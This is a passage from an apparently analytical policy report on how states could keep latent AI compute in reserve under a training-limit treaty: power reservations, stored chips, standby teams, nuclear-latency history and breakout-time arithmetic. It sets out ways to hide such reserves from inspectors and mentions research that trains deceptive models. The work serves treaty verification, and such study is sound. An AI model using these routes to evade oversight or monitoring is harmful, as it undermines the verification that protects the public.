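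Idle data centers in China often result from state planning. *MIT Technology Review* relayed Chinese press reports in March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. The figure is old and rests on local reporting, but the government also seems to have seen a problem. Spencer and Singh note that many projects were canceled and that senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centers. Even so, in 2025 China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

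Much of this construction is part of a national program, East Data, West Compute, which encourages companies to put data centers in the energy-rich west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China already had 633 large data centers in 2023, a year into the program. Distance from users delays responses to their questions but hardly matters for training, so some of these sites might be more useful to a hedger than to their present owners.

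### Grid reservations

A grid reservation is a claim on electricity for a data center that may not exist yet. It can be anything from an application in a queue to a finished connection with nothing attached. Only the finished connection removes the long wait for power.

Texas has the most striking example of the weaker kind. At the end of 2024, large users had asked ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, for 63 gigawatts of new connections. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reported that requests had reached 226 gigawatts by November 2025, and ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) put them at about 474 by June 2026. About 90 percent of this was for data centers. The requests come to more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, which is 85.5 gigawatts according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large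 Electricity Users* (2026).

Most of these data centers will probably never be built. For comparison, the 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, which hold a little under half of the world's AI computing power, total 19.6 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that only a small fraction of the requested capacity in Texas has received power. Joining the queue required little more than an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A developer who is unsure where power will arrive first has good reason to apply in several places and build in one. Counting requests as latent capability would therefore greatly overstate the American hedge.

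ERCOT is now trying to separate serious projects from the rest. It will study projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero, which is for those that already have land and financing. Applicants must supply technical data, and ERCOT can remove those that miss its deadlines. ERCOT expects to publish the group's final transmission plan in the fall of 2027, and any new lines would still take time to build. Spencer and Singh report that other grid operators are also asking for more money up front and giving priority to projects that are ready.

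These reforms make a reservation harder to keep as a hedge. Reserved power does not go out of date as cooling systems do, but a holder that never builds may lose its place, and regulators have good reason to take it away because factories and other users are waiting. A private company would struggle to hold a large reservation unused for ten years. A government could do so more easily, by exempting its own sites from the deadlines or by paying the utility to finish the connection and keep it free.

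A hedger might also accept a less reliable power connection to get one sooner. ERCOT is creating a way for large customers to connect if they agree to cut their demand when local lines are overloaded. These cuts are a nuisance for a company that serves users around the clock, but a government that wanted a reserve for training could tolerate some interruptions, because a training run can save its progress and resume later.

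Reserved places in the queue for equipment work similarly. Spencer and Singh describe a "scarcity mentality" among buyers of gas turbines, who rush to place orders because delivery takes five years or more. A party that received its turbines before an agreement began could skip both that wait and the wait for a grid connection. But of the 50 gigawatts of on-site power projects that Spencer and Singh's team tracked by satellite, about 75 percent had not started construction by February 2026.

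### Land banks

Land is the cheapest reserve, especially for a government that already owns it. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, from a list of 16, for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It considered the 16 sites suitable partly because they already had energy infrastructure.

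The department's purpose was to build quickly, and no compute agreement was expected. IFP, an American think tank, had argued that the United States would need to be able to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years to stay at the frontier of AI. A government that took this seriously would set aside large sites whether or not it expected to sign an agreement. Cities and companies also hold land for ordinary reasons, such as future expansion or the hope that its price will rise.

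Bare land stays usable longer than any building because it has no cooling or wiring to go out of date. However, permits may lapse, and neighbors who once accepted a project may later oppose it. Holding land also saves little time by itself, since a party with a fully permitted field but no power line could still face the full wait for a grid connection. If it instead held a former industrial site with a working substation, it might be able to start installing equipment almost as soon as the building was ready. The land most worth keeping therefore already has a large electricity supply, which makes it nearly as valuable as a grid reservation and much easier to explain.

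## What do stored chips and components add?

A party with an empty powered hall still needs chips, and storing finished ones in advance would remove the wait. Storing their components would help much less, because most are useless until a specialized factory assembles them.

### What a party could store

An accelerator, or specialized AI chip, combines parts from several factories. A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the small rectangles that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the dies and feed them data. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and stacks on a common base through thousands of tiny connections. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC also dominates packaging, and that no other company matches its scale or its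 yield, the share of chips that work.

| Stored item | What it still needs | Would the proposed agreements count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Servers, network, power and cooling | Yes, above a minimum number |
| Logic dies | Memory and advanced packaging | New ones, from the factory on; old loose ones perhaps not |
| High-bandwidth memory | Logic dies and advanced packaging | New stacks, under the MIRI draft; old loose ones perhaps not |
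| Optical and network parts | Accelerators to connect | Not while they are spare |
| Transformers and turbines | A site, and fuel or a power line | No |
| Chipmaking spares | A working chip factory | Exports of equipment, in two proposals; not spares at home |

Only finished accelerators are close to useful on their own. A state with a million dies can't train on them unless it also has memory and a packaging line.

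Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would track chip production, so inspectors would normally follow a new die from the foundry onward. They would probably miss dies and memory stacks already in a warehouse when the agreement starts. Under the MIRI draft, parties would list their sets of AI chips, but a party could argue that a bare die without memory is not yet a chip. This gap matters less if inspectors also watch packaging lines, since the loose parts have to pass through one.

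The other items support chips or the factories that make them. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light for the fast links that training needs. Stored transformers and turbines would save years of waiting for delivery and, unlike chips, they keep for decades. Spare parts for chipmaking machines would let a state cut off by foreign suppliers keep its factories running until the parts ran out. But a new wafer takes months to become a finished chip, so these spares would support a long rearmament better than a fast breakout.

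### The size and ownership of the world's stock

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, but the figure is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different because one new chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents.

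Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 percent, to specific companies. It assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If inspectors tracked all production from the first day of an agreement, any hidden reserve would have to come from chips that already existed.

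The total has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, with sales data updated on November 24, 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Figures for July 2026 in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply about 44 million, but they include sites under construction as well as working ones. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as Epoch AI had traced to China by the end of 2025.

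About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI traced only 5 percent to Chinese owners, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggling through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the traced chips gives China about 9 percent, which would explain most of the difference.

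Many chips are idle at any given time for ordinary reasons. The essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million, assuming that installation takes three months. The other 4 million would be more than three times China's traced holdings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips that Nvidia and other makers have not yet sold. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimates that more than $200 billion worth of AI chips are in warehouses. Zitron is a harsh critic of the industry and the figure may be too high, but even if the true figure is much smaller, a warehouse full of accelerators would be weak evidence of hedging.

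### Stockpiling ahead of export controls

The best-known stockpile of AI components is Chinese and consists mainly of memory. In December 2024, the United States began restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites estimates by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls and their start. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, at roughly eight stacks each.

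Huawei had also built up a large stock of logic dies that TSMC made before the controls tightened. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that these would last less than nine months. Wccftech's *China's AI accelerator industry is nothing without access to foreign HBM* reports that Huawei could get enough dies from TSMC and its Chinese foundry, SMIC, for 805,000 Ascend 910Cs but lacked the memory to complete them. This is hard to reconcile with a memory stockpile big enough for 1.6 million, unless Huawei had already used much of it or had to share it with other firms.

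The evidence for these amounts is moderate at best. They go back to one firm's estimates, chiefly in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and the news articles that repeat them add no independent confirmation. Later events do fit the claim that China was living off a limited reserve:

- In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).
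- By November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory, and smugglers were bringing it in through Hong Kong, according to Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*.
- As of November 25, no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei was selling accelerators with memory under its own brand, but had not said who made it.

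Higher memory prices alone would prove little, because memory is widely scarce. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries as AI companies buy up the supply.

Finished accelerators reached China through smuggling as well as legal purchases, and some of the evidence for smuggling comes from official trade records. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much. These records are evidence that chips entered China, but buyers may have started using most of them immediately instead of storing them.

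The memory stockpile gave Huawei time but did not end its dependence on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times China's own memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### How stored hardware loses value

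Stored chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If a party short of electricity filled its 1-gigawatt site with stored H100s, it would get little more than half the computing power it would get from Blackwell chips. A party with plenty of spare electricity would lose much less.

Counting in H100-equivalents understates the loss for some uses, because the unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that measure with one that also covers memory and the links between chips. Over a year, the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Old chips have therefore fallen behind faster at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

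Loose components age in a similar way. A die works only with the generations of memory its designers planned for, so a stockpile of old memory limits its owner to old chip designs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028. By then, a gigabyte that Huawei stores today would give it a much smaller fraction of the computing power Nvidia gets from the same amount.

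Physical decay is probably a smaller problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though experts disagree about how many. A chip in dry storage isn't exposed to the heat and constant load that wear out a working one. Moisture can still corrode its contacts, and the seals and hoses of liquid-cooled racks deteriorate. The owner may not discover a fault until they switch the machines on, so a careful hedger would test samples regularly and keep spares.

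Software support for old chips also ends. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100, its leading data center chip of 2017, from new versions of CUDA, the toolkit that most AI developers use to program its chips. Old chips keep working without support, and a hedger could archive a complete set of software and firmware (the basic software built into the hardware) that it knows to be reliable. But its engineers would have to fix new bugs themselves and adapt newer training methods to the old machines. A party that broke out of the agreement would probably lose its foreign suppliers' help anyway.

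Storing chips is also expensive. The servers and network for the 1-gigawatt site would cost about $20 billion. At a 7 percent cost of capital, leaving them in crates would cost $1.4 billion a year, more than twice as much as keeping the hall empty. The owner would also lose money as the equipment's resale price fell.

### A stored stock after three and five years

Suppose a party stores 5 percent of the world's AI computing power on the day an agreement begins. Epoch AI traced about that share to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. If the world total then grows by a factor *g* each year and all the stored chips survive, the stock's share after *n* years is 5 percent divided by *g*ⁿ.

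*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. The third row of the table assumes that factories keep producing as much each year as they did in the year before the agreement. At the slower growth rate, that would be 60 percent of the starting stock every year.

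| World chip production | Share at the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 3.3-fold a year | 5% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 5% | 0.32% | 0.05% |
| Output stays constant | 5% | 1.8% | 1.25% |
| No new chips | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The five-year figures in the top two rows are probably too low. Even at the slower rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 would grow to about 2 billion by 2030. At Blackwell's efficiency, these would need about 2,000 gigawatts, well above the generating capacity of the United States. Chips will become more efficient, but growth seems likely to slow before then. Even so, a party that hoped to catch up with rivals by using stored chips would lose most of its advantage within three years if chip production continued.

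A party that stored chips could still break a fixed training limit. Five percent of the 2025 stock is about 1 million H100-equivalents, which could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in under an hour, in 2030 as well as today. Depreciation is some reassurance to other parties that are afraid of losing a race, but those afraid that anyone at all will train a model above the limit should still worry about the old chips.

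### When production is frozen

An agreement that stopped chip production would remove the main cause of depreciation, which is competition from newer, better chips. Stored chips would make up a larger share of the world total as working chips failed. If 5 percent of working chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody could replace them, the stored share would grow from 5 percent to about 6.4 percent after five years. Suppliers would also have good reason to maintain software for old chips, since their customers would have no newer ones.

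A freeze would most increase the value of stored finished accelerators, spare network parts and replacement parts for servers. It would increase the value of loose dies and memory less, because their owner would still have to package them, and inspectors enforcing a ban on production would presumably be watching the packaging lines.

Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, and in the MIRI draft the cap is optional. The prospect of a cap would encourage governments and companies to buy early. China received 7 million memory stacks from Samsung, more than half of its reserve, in the month after the controls became public. Negotiators who announced a freeze several months ahead would invite the same rush for finished chips. They could discourage it by basing each party's allowance on what it held before the talks became public. However,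 they would need reliable records of who owned what on that date, and Epoch AI could trace only 78 percent of the 2025 stock to a particular company.

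## Can a state keep a training team on standby?

A party with a powered data hall and a stock of chips would still need people who could get thousands of chips to work together on one job. It could lawfully keep those people together for years by giving them other work, some of which the draft agreements would encourage. Maintaining their skills would be harder, because a team that obeyed a limit on training would never do a run as large as the one it was waiting for.

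### The skills a large run needs

The job of cluster engineers, who keep the chips working together, gets much harder as the cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average (an invented rate), a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes.

Other staff collect the data, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to train the model on. Programmers write the training code, which divides the model among the chips and controls the size of each adjustment to it. These groups can't work separately. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's researchers and systems engineers had to design that 2025 model together, including its shape. The web page *GPT-4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that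 no single cluster had enough computing power for the run. The team had to change its software to spread the run over several clusters.

Debugging at this scale is probably the easiest skill to lose. During the GPT-4.5 run, a rare bug in a summation function produced wrong results without stopping the job, and finding it took the engineers a lot of work. A team that ran only small jobs might never encounter such a bug.

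Repeating an old training run is easier than attempting a new one. Weights & Biases reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained its 2023 model, GPT-4, with far fewer people. A hedger that only wanted to pass a fixed limit could therefore manage with a smaller team than one that wanted to overtake the world's best model.

### How few people have these skills

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. They estimate that the leading companies have 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors that developers list for six models, a total they roughly doubled to cover companies that publish no such lists. For the smaller group that matters most, they cite David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150."

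Luan's number and the contributor lists suggest that a standby team could be small, although his number is one executive's impression and the lists include people who did not work on the training run. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors for a model that took about three times as much computing as the MIRI draft would allow. Even at $1 million a year each, 200 people would cost $200 million a year, less than a third of the cost of keeping a 1-gigawatt shell empty.

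The MIRI draft's job tracking would show where these researchers work. American and Chinese officials would also interview them, but a researcher's own government could sit in, which would probably discourage frank answers. Auditors would go to former AI labs and to projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Whistleblowers could get asylum and perhaps money.

These measures are better suited to finding a secret lab than to stopping a lawful standby team. If inspectors learned that 200 former language-model engineers all worked at one national weather center, they would have good reason to be suspicious but no breach to report.

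Some of the measures would even help a hedger. Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The team similarly proposes to fund safer research posts for former AI developers and to discourage those with sensitive knowledge from traveling to "rogue states." Both policies make experts less likely to help a country outside the agreement, but they also keep each party's experts at home, employed and easy to recall. Spreading the posts across many universities, rather than funding them at one large laboratory, would make the team harder to reassemble.

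### Lawful work that keeps a team in practice

Scher and colleagues recommend encouraging applied research in fields such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling. Ordinary use of existing models would also continue. The table compares six kinds of lawful work that a standby team could do.

| Lawful work | Honest purpose | Skills it keeps in use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
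| Serving existing models | Answering customers' requests | Operating very large clusters | Making a whole cluster work on one job |
| Permitted training runs | Small or specialized models | Data, training code | Scale, new methods |
| Weather and physics supercomputing | Forecasts and simulations | Debugging one job across thousands of machines | Data, training code |
| Scientific AI | New drugs and materials | Data, training code | Large general models |
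| Safety research | Making AI controllable | Understanding how training shapes behavior | Operating large clusters |
| Military AI below the cap | Intelligence analysis, logistics | Potentially all four, at small scale | Scale |

No single program covers all the work of a training team, but a government could come close by running a weather center and a permitted training program in the same organization. The center's forecasts would be just as useful to farmers and airlines if a minister also thought of the engineers as a reserve. The hedge would add almost nothing to the cost, and the accounts would list only a weather center and a research program.

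Permitted training is the activity closest to forbidden training. At the top of the MIRI draft's range, a team could run 1,000 H100s for a month, which would exercise every skill at about a hundredth of the scale of a 10^26 FLOP run. The team would have to use approved methods, so its knowledge would stay roughly where it was when the agreement began. That matters little if research has stopped everywhere else too.

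Safety research is harder to restrict because the agreement depends on it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits could end once certain conditions are met, including years of successful safety research. But researchers may have to train models that deceive users in order to study how models learn to do it, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

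Military programs would be the hardest to observe. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and restrict foreign inspectors more. A party could place its standby team at such a site for legitimate secrecy reasons, and other parties would learn less about what the team was practicing.

Even a busy team would lose experience as people left. If a tenth left each year, 59 percent of the original team would remain after five years and 35 percent after ten. The replacements would have learned about very large runs only from colleagues and records.

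### Sweden's "freedom of action"

Sweden spent about ten years preparing for nuclear weapons under the heading of research into protection against them. The Swedish National Defense Research Institute (FOA) had studied the subject since 1945. AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company, ran a civilian reactor program designed to support a weapons program if parliament ever wanted one. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), a history based on FOA's declassified files, concludes that Sweden had a latent capability by 1955.

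By 1958 Sweden's governing Social Democrats were deeply divided over the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's government put two programs before parliament. The device program would have prepared for production, with 395 staff and a budget of about 120 million kronor through 1965. The protection program would study the effects of nuclear attack and ways to survive it, with 283 staff (72 percent as many) and 100 million kronor. Parliament chose protection in July 1958. Under the policy of "freedom of action," Sweden would wait to see how the world developed and lose little time if it later decided to build weapons.

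The 1958 bill ruled out research aimed directly at weapon design unless parliament approved it. This rule was hard to follow because planning protection against a weapon requires knowing how it works. A Social Democratic committee acknowledged the problem in 1959 and proposed that the government rule on doubtful cases. In 1960 the government refused FOA 5.6 million kronor for design studies and issued a directive against research meant to provide "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons."

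That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi nevertheless completed reports for FOA on how to produce weapons material, with detailed costs and staffing. Olof Forssberg, a Defense Department lawyer who investigated the program in 1987, concluded that FOA had never broken its limits, but Jonter thinks it did on a few occasions. He considers the defenses that the directive did not bind the Supreme Commander, for whom FOA was gathering the information, and that it banned research but not supplying information. He replies that a limit was pointless if FOA could escape it by changing the client or the wording, which seems right. From the 1962/63 budget year, the government left the ban out of its instructions. Jonter suspects it wanted to avoid asking an increasingly hostile parliament for permission.

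*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes protection research as, in practice, "a cover" for technical preparations. The research kept trained staff at work and produced design studies, cost estimates and production plans, but not the whole supply chain. When the option ended in 1968, Sweden still lacked a plant and a key material needed to make fissile material, and had not finished adapting its aircraft. In 1965 military planners expected production to take five and a half years from a decision, down from the seven they had estimated two years earlier.

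Sharing a reactor program with civilian industry saved the Swedish military money but made it dependent on civilian choices. As the program fell behind, the expected date of the first weapon slipped from 1966 to 1972. The United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb, then cut the price of its reactor fuel and sold it only to buyers who promised not to use it for weapons. Swedish industry switched to reactors that used this fuel, so the military could no longer rely on the civilian program.

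Political support fell sharply at about the same time. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes favored nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed them, but by 1965, 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent opposed. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that nuclear weapons would threaten its new fighter program. Many officers also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. According to the National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016), American intelligence analysts described how the Supreme Commander, Torsten Rapp, kept asking for research funds and how Erlander, who had privately decided against the bomb, kept delaying.

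The decisive refusal came in 1966, when FOA asked for 6 million kronor to broaden its preparations and instead received 3 million for other defense research. In 1968 Parliament accepted that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and the government signed the NPT that August. FOA moved staff and equipment into materials research, and many of its nuclear experts later worked on disarmament. By 1972 FOA had shut down its plutonium laboratory.

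Protection research has a close counterpart in AI. A government could reasonably want to know what a rival's forbidden model might do, and its researchers could argue that they had to build something similar to find out. The Swedish case also suggests that a standby team can become less useful even if it is never disbanded. If AI companies adopted chips and networks that were good only for running finished models, the engineers operating them would get less practice in the skills used to train models.

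Switzerland kept a much smaller team for longer. Its nuclear option also depended on industry. Cerutti, in *Neutralité et sécurité*, quotes the defense minister, Paul Chaudet, as writing in 1956 that military use of atomic energy was closely tied to civilian progress. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, describes what followed. Planners wanted a group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff in five years, but Chaudet's successor, Nello Celio, allowed only two or three people. In April 1969 the Military Department created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, whose later task was to keep Switzerland close to a weapons capability within the limits of the NPT. The committee met 27 times in almost 20 years and cost about 68,000 francs from 1970 to 1972. Other projects gradually took over its agenda. Members several times discussed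 how to buy and store uranium, but nobody mentioned that the government already had five and a half tons in storage. The committee eventually asked the government to dissolve it, which happened in November 1988.

Larger states have kept teams too. Iran retained scientists from its former weapons program, and the United States has kept staff ready to resume nuclear testing.

### Stored models as substitute staff

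AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so a party could keep trained models in place of some engineers. Unlike engineers, stored models don't retire, emigrate or forget. The party could also store the training code and fault records from its last large run for the models to use years later. Tracking researchers' jobs would not reveal such a reserve.

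There is strong evidence that models can do this work when it involves programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on difficult tasks with checkable answers.

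METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds evidence from inside a leading company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

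These estimates are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold, and a calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

A bigger problem for a hedger is that the study describes a company that trains large models all the time. It doesn't estimate how many engineers a state could do without if it restarted training after five idle years. The state might run into a silent bug like the one in the GPT-4.5 run, where the engineers got no warning that the results were wrong. A model that excels at tasks with checkable answers may be less help with such bugs, and it can't replace a failed chip or a loose cable.

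Models also need chips to run, and under the MIRI draft most of those chips would be at monitored sites. But Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Some useful preparation might even be allowed, because a model that reviewed old training code or wrote a plan for restarting an old run would not be improving any training method.

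A party would therefore probably keep a smaller human team, mostly people who had worked on a very large run, and leave much of the programming to stored models. Inspectors would find this arrangement harder to notice than 200 former colleagues in one building. They could look for it by asking parties to declare their stored models and by checking the work those models did at monitored sites.

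## How much time does each hedge save?

A hedge shortens breakout time only if it removes the wait for the long-lead item, the one that takes longest to get. In a breakout, a party would seek power, a building, chips and staff at the same time, and it could not put a training site together until it had all four. If electricity took three years to get, a standby team would save the party no time.

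### The formula

Breakout time = the longest of the power, building, chip and staffing times + installation and training time

Anything the party already has counts as zero. The endpoint is a finished training run at a new 1-gigawatt site, and the example uses these assumptions:

| Item | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Power | 36 months |
| Building | 18 months |
| Chips | 12 months |
| Staff | 6 months |
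| Installation and training | 7 months |

The three-year estimate for power is optimistic where a grid connection takes five to ten years, but it roughly matches the longest typical wait for a transformer. The estimate for building time is close to recent experience. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 2.1 years as the total time to build a gigawatt-scale data center. Subtracting five months for interior work and machines leaves about 20 months. The chip and staffing times are guesses, since no state has tried this.

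The last item allows five months for installation and two for training. In two months, a 1-gigawatt site full of Blackwell chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,000 times the MIRI draft's limit.

A party might also train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods could start later and still finish ahead. This reason would be weaker if an agreement had stopped progress in both. Each extra month of training would add a month to every result below, but wouldn't change the differences between them.

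| What the party already has | Longest remaining wait | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Power, 36 months | 43 months |
| Stored chips only | Power, 36 months | 43 months |
| Reserved power only | Building, 18 months | 25 months |
| Power and a shell | Chips, 12 months | 19 months |
| Power, a shell and chips | Staff, 6 months | 13 months |
| Power, a shell, chips and a team | None | 7 months |

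Amazon was recently in much the same position as the party with stored chips. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), the company expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that. It put some of them in warehouses because the sites they were meant for had too little power. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese news report on the same internal documents, adds that those sites had room for more racks. Amazon thus had the chips, the floor space and presumably the staff, but not enough power to run the stored racks.

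### Why hedges are worth more together

How much time a hedge saves depends heavily on which other hedges the party has. The table below compares the time each hedge saves on its own with the time it saves a party that already has the other three.

| Hedge | Saved on its own | Saved when added to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved power | 18 months | 36 months |
| Shell without power | 0 months | 18 months |
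| Stored chips | 0 months | 12 months |
| Standby team | 0 months | 6 months |

A party with only reserved power saves 18 months, while any of the other three hedges saves nothing on its own. All four together save 36 months. Economists call such goods complements, because having one makes the others more valuable. The formula also implies that adding a hedge never makes another less valuable.

Reserved power is the most valuable of the four hedges and the easiest to explain. A government can justify a new substation by pointing to factories, electric cars or a growing city, without mentioning AI. It can also benefit without finishing the connection. If ordering transformers early cut the wait for power from 36 months to 18, breakout time would fall to 25 months, the same as with a finished connection, because the building would still take 18 months. Inspectors who looked only for completed,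 unused power lines would miss these early orders.

However, reserved power can be lost. 龙 reports that Amazon's internal "Secured Power at Risk" dashboard tracks, among other things, contracts under which projects could lose reserved power if they fall behind schedule.

Power and buildings also save the most time per dollar. A 1-gigawatt powered shell would cost about $650 million a year to keep empty and would cut breakout time by 24 months. Storing the chips to fill it would cost another $1.4 billion a year and save only six more months. A team of 200 would cost perhaps $200 million a year and save another six months, but it would save nothing if the party still had to wait a year for chips. A government on a budget might well stop at the powered shell and accept a breakout time of 19 months.

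The formula is too strict in two ways. It gives stored chips no value without new power, but a party could replace older chips with them at sites that are already running. It would then get more computing power from the same electricity, without waiting for a grid connection. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg column, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested such swaps to companies waiting for new sites.

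The formula also treats the length of every wait as certain. Suppose power and a building are each equally likely to take 12 or 24 months, independently of each other. Each takes 18 months on average, but the party has to wait for the later of the two, which takes 21 months on average. A shell would therefore save this party three months on average, but the formula would show no saving if it used only the two averages. 龙 quotes the research firm Bernstein as saying that permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware all move at different speeds and rarely line up.

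### If other states stop selling chips

The example assumes that a party can still buy chips after it breaks out. This is reasonable for a state with its own complete supply chain, but no state has one today, and the remaining parties to an agreement would probably stop selling to a violator. If replacing foreign suppliers took five years (an invented figure), chips would become the slowest item to obtain. Breakout would then take 67 months with no hedge. Stored chips would cut that to 43 months, but reserved power would not shorten it.

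The difference is even larger for a party that already has empty data halls with power. It would need the full 67 months without stockpiled chips and 13 with them, so the stockpile would save four and a half years. China may be closer to this position than to the main example, since it has many underused data centers and depends on foreign memory. Reserved grid capacity probably matters more for the United States, where power is the more common bottleneck. A rule that limited only one kind of hedge would therefore affect the two countries very differently.

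### What the order of purchases reveals

A state that planned to begin installation on a fixed date would arrange power 36 months ahead, start the building 18 months ahead, order chips 12 months ahead and recruit staff 6 months ahead. An ordinary company would follow much the same sequence. 卜 reports that the large cloud companies normally buy servers and network equipment only months before a site opens, because they don't want chips that they can't switch on and that may soon be outdated.

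The order of these steps is therefore weak evidence of whether a project is commercial, but it helps to show how close the project is to starting. A party that secures power, finishes a building shell and then buys nothing for three years may be keeping an option open, or may have lost its tenant. If it then starts buying chips and recruiting people who have run very large training jobs, it is probably within a year or so of using the site. These later steps save fewer months than the power connection did, but evidence of them is more urgent because less time remains before the site is in use.

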